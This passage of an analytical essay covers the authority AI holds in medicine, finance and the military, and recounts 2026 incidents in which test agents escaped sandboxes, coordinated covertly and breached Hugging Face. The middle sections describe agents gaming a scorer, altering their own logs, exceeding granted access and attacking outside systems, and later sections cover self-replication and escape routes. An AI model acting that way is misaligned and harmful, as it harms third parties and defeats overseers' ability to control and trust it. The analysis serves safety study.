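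Automated insulin pumps go further and physically control treatment. The FDA approved the first, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background supply of insulin every five minutes. Nobody approves each adjustment, and a serious error could injure a patient overnight. Engineers therefore limited how much insulin the pump can deliver automatically and made it leave automatic mode when the sensor's readings look unreliable. The pump follows a control method that its designers chose and tested, unlike Pan and colleagues' simulated diabetes agent, which learned its own way of giving insulin.

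The FDA's review is stricter than anything a grid operator's advisory agent faces, but most AI devices don't need a large clinical trial. More than nine in ten reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA has also dealt with updates more directly than electricity regulators have. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for changing a model and testing the changes. It may then make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one.

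Some software that advises clinicians gets no regulatory review. A 2016 law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently check the basis for its recommendations. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of advisory software that can be used without its review, for example by including some programs that offer a single recommendation where only one is medically appropriate. Doctors can also type a case into a general chatbot, which no regulator has authorised for diagnosis.

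States can also authorise AI systems to act in medicine. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The programme excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The pilot gives real authority to a general-purpose kind of AI, and it came sooner than the slow history of hospital prediction tools would suggest. Its reach is still small, because the system continues treatments that a clinician has already started and a pharmacist can question a renewal before the patient takes anything.

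### Armed forces

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so the caution they find in hospitals isn't evidence of caution with weapons. Armed forces also publish much less about what their systems do. The available documents give a clearer picture of what commanders are allowed to do than of current practice.

Since around 1980, US warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person choosing each target. The crew decide when to switch on its automatic mode and can stop it, but a missile may arrive seconds after the radar finds it. Under such time pressure, requiring a person's approval can achieve little. In March 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and nobody had time to check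 the classification. They relied on it and fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen.

AI now speeds up the choice of targets too. US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that machine learning had helped it narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the results. In the same year +972 Magazine, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking information. If the officers' account is right, human approval did little to limit the system's influence.

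The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon does not ban these weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The Pentagon's own senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Defensive systems such as the Phalanx are exempt from that review when they target missiles or other equipment, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

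In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier could limit military use of AI more strictly than the law and Pentagon policy do. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which it considered today's models too unreliable to control. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to seek contracts that permit any lawful use of AI. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a contractor should not be able to veto military decisions.

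Anthropic kept its two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

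The dispute shows that a government can punish a supplier for insisting on a safeguard and turn to a competitor. It is not evidence that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to favour safer systems in many civilian industries, but in this case it worked partly in the other direction because the customer wanted fewer restrictions. A writer in War on the Rocks doubts that AI companies' voluntary restraint will suffice, and urges defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command. That warning is based on how agents behaved in a company's tests, not on any known military deployment.

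Governments have been firmest about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, but neither country set out how the other could check this. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* contains a broader commitment, to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" matters because a president might have only minutes to judge whether an attack is under way, and a model that filtered satellite or radar data could influence that judgement even if it could not launch a missile.

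In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported it as a false alarm. He could reason this way because the computer's report was crude enough to look odd. An officer might find it harder to reject a more persuasive assessment that came with a confident explanation. A promise that humans will control the launch decision leaves open how much AI may shape the warning they receive.

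### Comparing the sectors

The table compares the strength of formal approval with the harm one failure could plausibly do. The last column is a judgement about scale, because investigators have not attributed a disaster in any of these sectors to a general-purpose agent.

| Sector | AI's most consequential role | Who approves it | Time to intervene | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
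| Power grids | Narrow models in some controllers; agents review outages | Mostly the utility, under NERC standards | Hours for planning, less than a second for some faults | Blackout across a region |
| Nuclear plants | Mainly analysis and support | The plant, with NRC approval for major safety changes | Depends on the system | Serious accident at one site |
| Finance | Automated trading and some lending decisions | Mostly the firm, within regulators' limits | Often none before automatic halts | Market crash, possibly international |
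| Medicine | Diagnosis; automatic insulin delivery | FDA for devices, often nobody for advice | Minutes to months | One patient, or many if a shared model fails |
| Armed forces | Target recommendations and automatic defence | The armed forces themselves | Seconds to hours | War, and in the worst case nuclear war |

Civilian nuclear power and medical devices have the strongest checks on AI, and a single error there usually has a local effect. A fault in a widely used medical model could hurt more people, but doctors would have a chance to notice a pattern before the fault affected most patients. Grid operators are cautious about giving new AI active control, but they could relax that caution without asking a regulator. A blackout as large as the one in 2003 would fall well short of world-scale reach. A blackout that damaged equipment across a continent and lasted for months might reach that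 scale, but none of the agents described in grid operators' accounts has the controls to cause one directly.

Finance relies more on stopping software when prices move too far than on keeping it out. This has worked reasonably well for sudden crashes, which everyone can see. It offers less protection against a slow build-up of similar loans or investments, because prices may look healthy until many firms try to sell at once.

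Failures of military AI systems could do the most damage, and outsiders can rarely inspect how these systems are approved. The nuclear commitments are strong evidence that the United States and China do not intend to give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about the systems that advise commanders, especially in a crisis where each side fears that the other will act first.

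## Have AI systems gone beyond the access they were given?

Grid operators, hospitals and armed forces decide how much access to give an AI system, but AI agents have also taken access that nobody gave them. While OpenAI was testing a large group of its agents in July 2026, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had not bought or approved the agents, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of them, so the checks that customers and regulators apply to a finished product could not have prevented the break-in.

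This is the best-documented case so far of AI agents gaining reach they were not given, and the clearest known case of agents doing so to game a proxy. OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed what the agents did, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it.

### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To prove an attack had worked, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden on the target machine. Retrieving the flag was a proxy for skill at attacking software. The instructions told each agent to get it through one specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail.

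Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agent could run programs and install software packages from an internal store, which OpenAI provided so that agents would not have to contact outside suppliers. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same store, and each could see traces that others left there.

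OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the test without several safeguards that it uses in its products, leaving the sandbox as almost the only thing containing the agents. It switched off the classifiers that detect and block high-risk cyber activity. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions about staying within bounds and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they take effect.

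### Tasks that no agent could solve

According to OpenAI, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible, because it is hard to know in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. Their estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks in a way nobody intended.

An agent with an impossible task cannot raise its score by doing the task better, so it can either stop or look for another way to get the flag. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and contact other agents. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

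Training had also rewarded this kind of probing. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. The training process counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

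Unlike the boat-racing agent of 2016, which gamed its score with the controls it already had, the agent with the social media post did so by acquiring new ones. Its objective did not include control of the machine, which was useful only for getting the reward.

### Two months of warnings

The first attempts came in May, in training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but could not open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to reach them through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. One agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login to search the site for a missing file, two months before the break-in.

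OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Staff found the takeover, shut the store down and blocked the routes the agents had used |
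| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and contact with one another through a fresh copy of the store | Restarted the tests on 7 July and missed what followed |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July.

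This record supports one premise of the gatekeeping argument, that the behaviour would show up early and in work that mattered little, since it began over a spreadsheet. It counts against another, that seeing the behaviour would lead people to fix or withdraw the agents. OpenAI repaired the store and restarted the tests within two days, with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade, so it had less excuse for missing the signs than a hospital might.

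### A check that did not exist

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined it.

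Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to deceive that scorer.

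This became a large collective project. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to alter the records of their own work or interfere with the scoring. One agent coordinated many of these efforts and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents searched Hugging Face for material from other runs of the test, hoping it would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to help.

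About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. At least one agent declined after concluding that the activity was malicious.

The investigators disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face's team thought the agents wanted benchmark materials and reference solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they knew how to calculate the flags. METR's explanation fits these facts better, although agents looking for answers may have begun the search and others may have joined for different reasons.

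The difference affects what a company should learn from the attack. Hiding the answers better would remove the reason to break in if the agents had only wanted answers, but these agents had the answers and extended their reach anyway, because they expected a strict scorer to reject them. Announcing stricter checks may not prevent gaming either, because an agent that cannot do the task and does not give up may try to get round those checks too.

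The agents may not have wanted to do damage, but they seem to have known that the attack was wrong. METR examined their chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. It found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group's research. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July, before METR's examination, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

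Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, in order to get information for the others. A simple account of proxy gaming doesn't easily explain this, because an agent concerned only with its own score would not do it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to the improvised board. The group was still trying to beat the scorer, but training for cooperation helps explain why so many agents worked on it together.

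### How far to trust the investigation

METR's account is only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates in scope, agreed the questions in advance and could redact non-public information. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were far too long to read in full, so they relied on agents to analyse them. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

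METR warns that these analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It could not rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately misleading. The order of events is fairly certain because OpenAI and Hugging Face kept their own records. The counts are approximate, and the claims about motive are the least certain.

The transcripts are not entirely reliable. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in altering parts of it. In their reasoning, the agents consistently described this as a way to fool the automated scorer, not people, and every successful case METR found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in at least 96 of the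 transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different records, but METR's finding means a future investigator could not assume that a transcript is accurate.

### What the agents reached, and who stopped them

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They got from a single machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used a customer's account on another software service, and took over a testing environment that a customer had set up on Modal, a cloud provider, but did not breach Modal's own systems.

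The known harm was small by comparison. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. The company reported no effect on customers' other datasets or models. Staff had to trace the intrusion and replace credentials, and the company reported the intrusion to the police. The harm was limited mostly because the agents had a narrow aim. If they had been trying to destroy data, they could probably have done far more damage with the same access.

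OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board shut down at the same moment, including all the most important coordinators. METR could not find out why, but it thinks some external process ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed all running out of budget at once. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

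Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. It discovered its connection to the attack because of a second break-in on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to take administrative control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they realised that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident.

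By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and twelve since they had reached the internet. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems and later shut down the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

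### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI says the same models behave very differently inside its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its task. It reports that the software and instructions surrounding ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than a hundred. It also says the automatic reviewer in its programming tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI checked. METR did not assess the safeguards, but it thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

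These are the company's own preliminary results, but they make it unlikely that an ordinary customer's agent would have behaved the same way. They are less reassuring about a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a hundredfold reduction would still leave about a dozen of the 1,200 participants. Those agents might never have found one another, or one capable agent among them might have been enough.

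About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, so the behaviour was not limited to an experimental model. The version used in the attack differed from the released one largely in the controls around the model, because OpenAI had removed the released version's safeguards for the test.

### Other incidents of 2026

Several similar incidents came to light during the summer and autumn. OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and had tried to upload malicious software to RubyGems, a public repository where programmers download code. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company's agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing how its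 agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state's attorney general alleges unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information. That would be more serious than reading benchmark data, but no court has tested the claim. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these incidents public. Some of the incidents may have involved nothing worse than a forbidden connection, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI.

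The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. If this account is right, OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had misconfigured. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Although the result for the organisations was much the same, these cases may involve less acquisition of new access than the attack on Hugging Face. If a misconfigured test left the internet open,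 the agents already had internet access and lacked only permission to use it against outsiders.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber testing. If the runs were independent, the true rate is plausibly between about 5 and 14 percent. In one incident, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places this incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 on its scale for loss of control. It describes each as a case in which a model acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

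The institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, in a fully simulated environment with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. Completing an attack takes both ability and inclination, so Astra's higher rate could reflect an increase in either. Even if the model has only become better at an attack it was already inclined to make, it is more dangerous when its controls fail.

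All these agents were in training or under test, not working for customers. That is partly because developers remove safeguards for tests and ask models to attack things. It may also be because developers keep detailed records of tests and search them afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst ones. Until they do, the small number of known cases in ordinary use will be weak evidence that such cases are rare.

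### An alignment failure or a security failure?

AI safety researchers have mostly treated these incidents as failures of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers wanted. Much of the evidence supports this view. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These researchers expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. In July, investigators could read the agents' plans only because the agents wrote them out openly.

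Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly seen this as a failure to take basic precautions. OpenAI gave many agents a shared login, relied on a package store to keep them off the internet, and restarted its tests after learning that agents had taken over the store. The main objection is that the agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, and no security team can repair a flaw before someone finds it. But a team can arrange its defences so that one flaw does not give access to everything, and OpenAI now says that it should have had more overlapping controls.

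In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with the practitioners that the incidents were primarily security failures and that OpenAI's protections were inadequate. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they do not consider the control of AI agents solved, because agents will keep improving and the methods must improve with them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect additional spending on control to bring more benefit than additional spending on alignment.

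Which reading is right matters less for July than for later systems. Better containment would have stopped the July agents whatever their objectives were, and they would also have stopped if they had been disposed to give up on impossible tasks. The readings differ over models that can defeat carefully designed controls. If such models are far off, developers can rely mostly on security, but if they are close, containing a misaligned model only gains time. The alleged escape of 20 September gives some support to both readings, because the improved controls failed to hold the agent but revealed it quickly.

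Events have also changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. Their original essay on AI as a normal technology concentrated on widespread deployment. They now think they gave too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how fast it could be in some fields, such as cybersecurity.

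These concessions matter for the question of reach. The argument that hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly still stands, but a model can reach outside systems before any hospital or bank has considered using it. The approvals that Kapoor and Narayanan relied on come after development. Until then, safety depends on the developer's own precautions, which one of the best-funded developers in the world neglected.

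They argue that AI abilities and their effects grow gradually enough for society to respond, which they call the continuity hypothesis. The behaviour of "rogue" agents became public, they say, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction to fairly small harms has been fierce, and they credit safety campaigners for keeping up the pressure. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

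The July attack partly supports the continuity hypothesis. It was a warning that did little damage, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and many others are acting on it. But OpenAI did not act in time on the warnings of May and June, which also did little damage. The claim about incompetence is weaker. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so their failure to hide from people is weak evidence of how well they could do it. And an incident becomes public only if somebody detects it, so the known cases would look clumsy even if more skilful ones existed.

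In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had described a different way around slow adoption in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that AI's effect on jobs depends on how quickly organisations change, whereas the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They added that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology. They were writing about people who misuse AI and did not apply the point to AI systems acting without human direction. Extending it to such systems is an inference, though the attack on Hugging Face fits it well, because OpenAI's agents did not need the company to adopt them in order to get in.

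The comparison with a criminal is limited because a criminal who loses one computer can buy another, whereas these agents depended on OpenAI to run their models. Most of the activity ended when their runs did. Unless agents can keep themselves running elsewhere, which tests of self-replication try to measure, at least one organisation has to adopt them by giving them computers and leaving them switched on.

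## What separates unauthorised access from world-scale reach?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator access to another company's servers, but most of them stopped running within days. To harm a large share of humanity, a system that began with similar access would usually have to keep running, obtain money and computing power, get people to help it, affect the physical world and survive attempts to stop it. It would also need a reason to go that far, and many flawed objectives don't provide one.

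### Bounded and open-ended proxies

A proxy is task-bound if a system can finish raising it. An agent that has to retrieve one piece of data gains nothing from further access once the scorer has accepted the data. A proxy is open-ended if a higher score is always possible, as with the total profit of an investment fund. An agent scored on profit could always benefit from more money, better information or fewer competitors.

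Suppose an agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and expects to succeed 98 percent of the time with its present access. If it tries to get more access, it has a 5 percent chance of being caught and scoring 0, and is otherwise certain to succeed. Trying would lower its expected score from 0.98 to 0.95. If the task were impossible with its present access, trying would instead raise its expected score from 0 to 0.95. An agent with a task-bound proxy therefore has little reason to seek reach when the task is easy, and a strong reason when the task is impossible without more access. The agents in OpenAI's test were roughly in the second situation.

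A proxy with a maximum score isn't task-bound unless the task also ends. In Cohen and Hutter's camera example, the hypothetical agent can score at most 1, but its task never ends because it can always do more to protect the camera.

Most current language-model agents work on tasks that end. This was true in the best-documented incidents of 2026, where the objectives included capturing a flag and finishing a spreadsheet, and the agents at Hugging Face mostly took material related to their test. This behaviour is consistent with a motive to gain only local reach. But organisations also run agents on tasks with no natural stopping point, such as watching a power grid for outages, and a company could tell an agent to keep raising revenue.

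A trained model may also pursue something other than its score. OpenAI's agents carried habits of persistence and cooperation from training into a setting where nobody wanted those habits. In some mathematical models, the best strategy for many objectives is to keep options open or gain power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that these results don't show that trained systems will follow the best strategy. A motive to seek unlimited reach is therefore plausible in some future systems, but the evidence for it in present systems is weak.

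### Staying active and paying for it

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. An agent could keep running after its developer shut it down only if it had a copy of its weights and other computers to run them on.

The UK AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself without human help. In an early round, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries for 15 of the 20 types of task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance for nine types.

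The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, and struggled to copy themselves onto those computers and keep access to them. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would require completing every stage in order without anyone noticing.

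Having to complete every stage greatly lowers a model's chance of success. If a model had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent. A failed attempt may alert a bank or a cloud provider, and a model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again.

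*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) makes the bolder claim that systems of the time had already crossed the "self-replication red line". It tested the whole process, whereas earlier work had tested the parts. Both findings can be right, because the difficulty depends on where a model starts. If its weights are already on a machine it controls, it mainly has to copy files and start a program. A leading company's model would first have to get its weights off guarded servers.

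An agent also doesn't need a secret copy if its owner leaves it running. Sienicki and Sienicki note that scheduled tasks, stored memory and an institution's dependence on a service can keep an AI process going without any drive for self-preservation. OpenAI unknowingly kept its agents running during the July attack. At present, an agent seems more likely to keep its computing power because its owner hasn't noticed a problem than because it has escaped.

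An escaped system would have to keep paying for computers. In the early RepliBench results, models could use cloud providers' websites, rent suitable machines and handle cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they completely failed a test of the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. The AI Security Institute concluded that, without human help, the models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services.

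If renting a server able to run a strong model cost $20 an hour, a hundred of them would cost about $17.5 million a year. A successful criminal group might be able to afford that, but the supplier could still cancel the account, and a hundred servers is a very small fraction of what the AI companies own.

An AI system could also get computers by breaking into them. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in late 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025. That was also the first year a model completed a task that would typically require a person with more than ten years' experience.

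The institute's simulated network attack was harder. The institute built a computer network to resemble a possible target and placed nine flags along the route of one long attack. It published results for the first three flags, and tested each in isolation. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three but seldom found the other two.

Those results are out of date. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in a narrow set of tests, the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and recent models exceeded the earlier trend. The later simulation in which GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks also suggests that models' cyber abilities have grown.

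A simulated network is easier to break into than a real one in at least one respect, because its designers made sure there was a way through. A real network may have no such route, and its staff may notice the attempt. But tests can also understate what a model could do. The institute raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving its instructions and tools. The evidence suggests that breaking into badly defended computers is now a much smaller obstacle than keeping control of them. Hugging Face, for example, locked the remaining agents out once it understood what was happening.

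### Human help

People could provide much of what an escaped system lacks, such as a bank account, a signature or a pair of hands, so its reach depends partly on how well it can persuade them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly when those trained people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in persuasion, unlike in chess.

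*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, comparing how well AI and skilled people persuade others. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

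The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, their effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. Across these experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

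Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion correlated more closely with the number of factual claims than with the number of accurate ones.

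In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

This barely tests the prediction. Part of £1 is very little to give up, and many people donate to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier study for using a £20 bonus in the same way, because its result is little evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The debaters and canvassers also worked without the teams and tools that the prediction allows.

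The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, because trained people were evidently not close to the limit at changing opinions by text. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines win where speed matters, but they expect speed to matter in few areas, and changing opinions by text appears to be one of them. A closer test might be an authorised security exercise in which AI models and professional testers try to talk company staff into breaking a rule, when doing so could get the staff disciplined.

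The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters for an AI system that needs an accomplice for years, but much less for one that needs somebody to approve a single request the same day.

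The prediction also covers only part of what an AI system would need. An agent with money can pay people to help, and a courier who delivers a parcel for an ordinary fee isn't acting against their own interests. Many tasks look harmless to the person doing them. The main obstacle to an agent hiring people may be identity checks and banking rules, rather than any limit on persuasion.

Persuading one person should not be enough to gain control of anything very dangerous. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a well-designed institution divides authority so that one conversation can't transfer it. If an agent had a 20 percent chance of deceiving each official, requiring three independent approvals would reduce its chance of success to 0.8 percent. The protection would be weaker if all three officials relied on the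 same report, especially if the agent had written it.

### Physical effects

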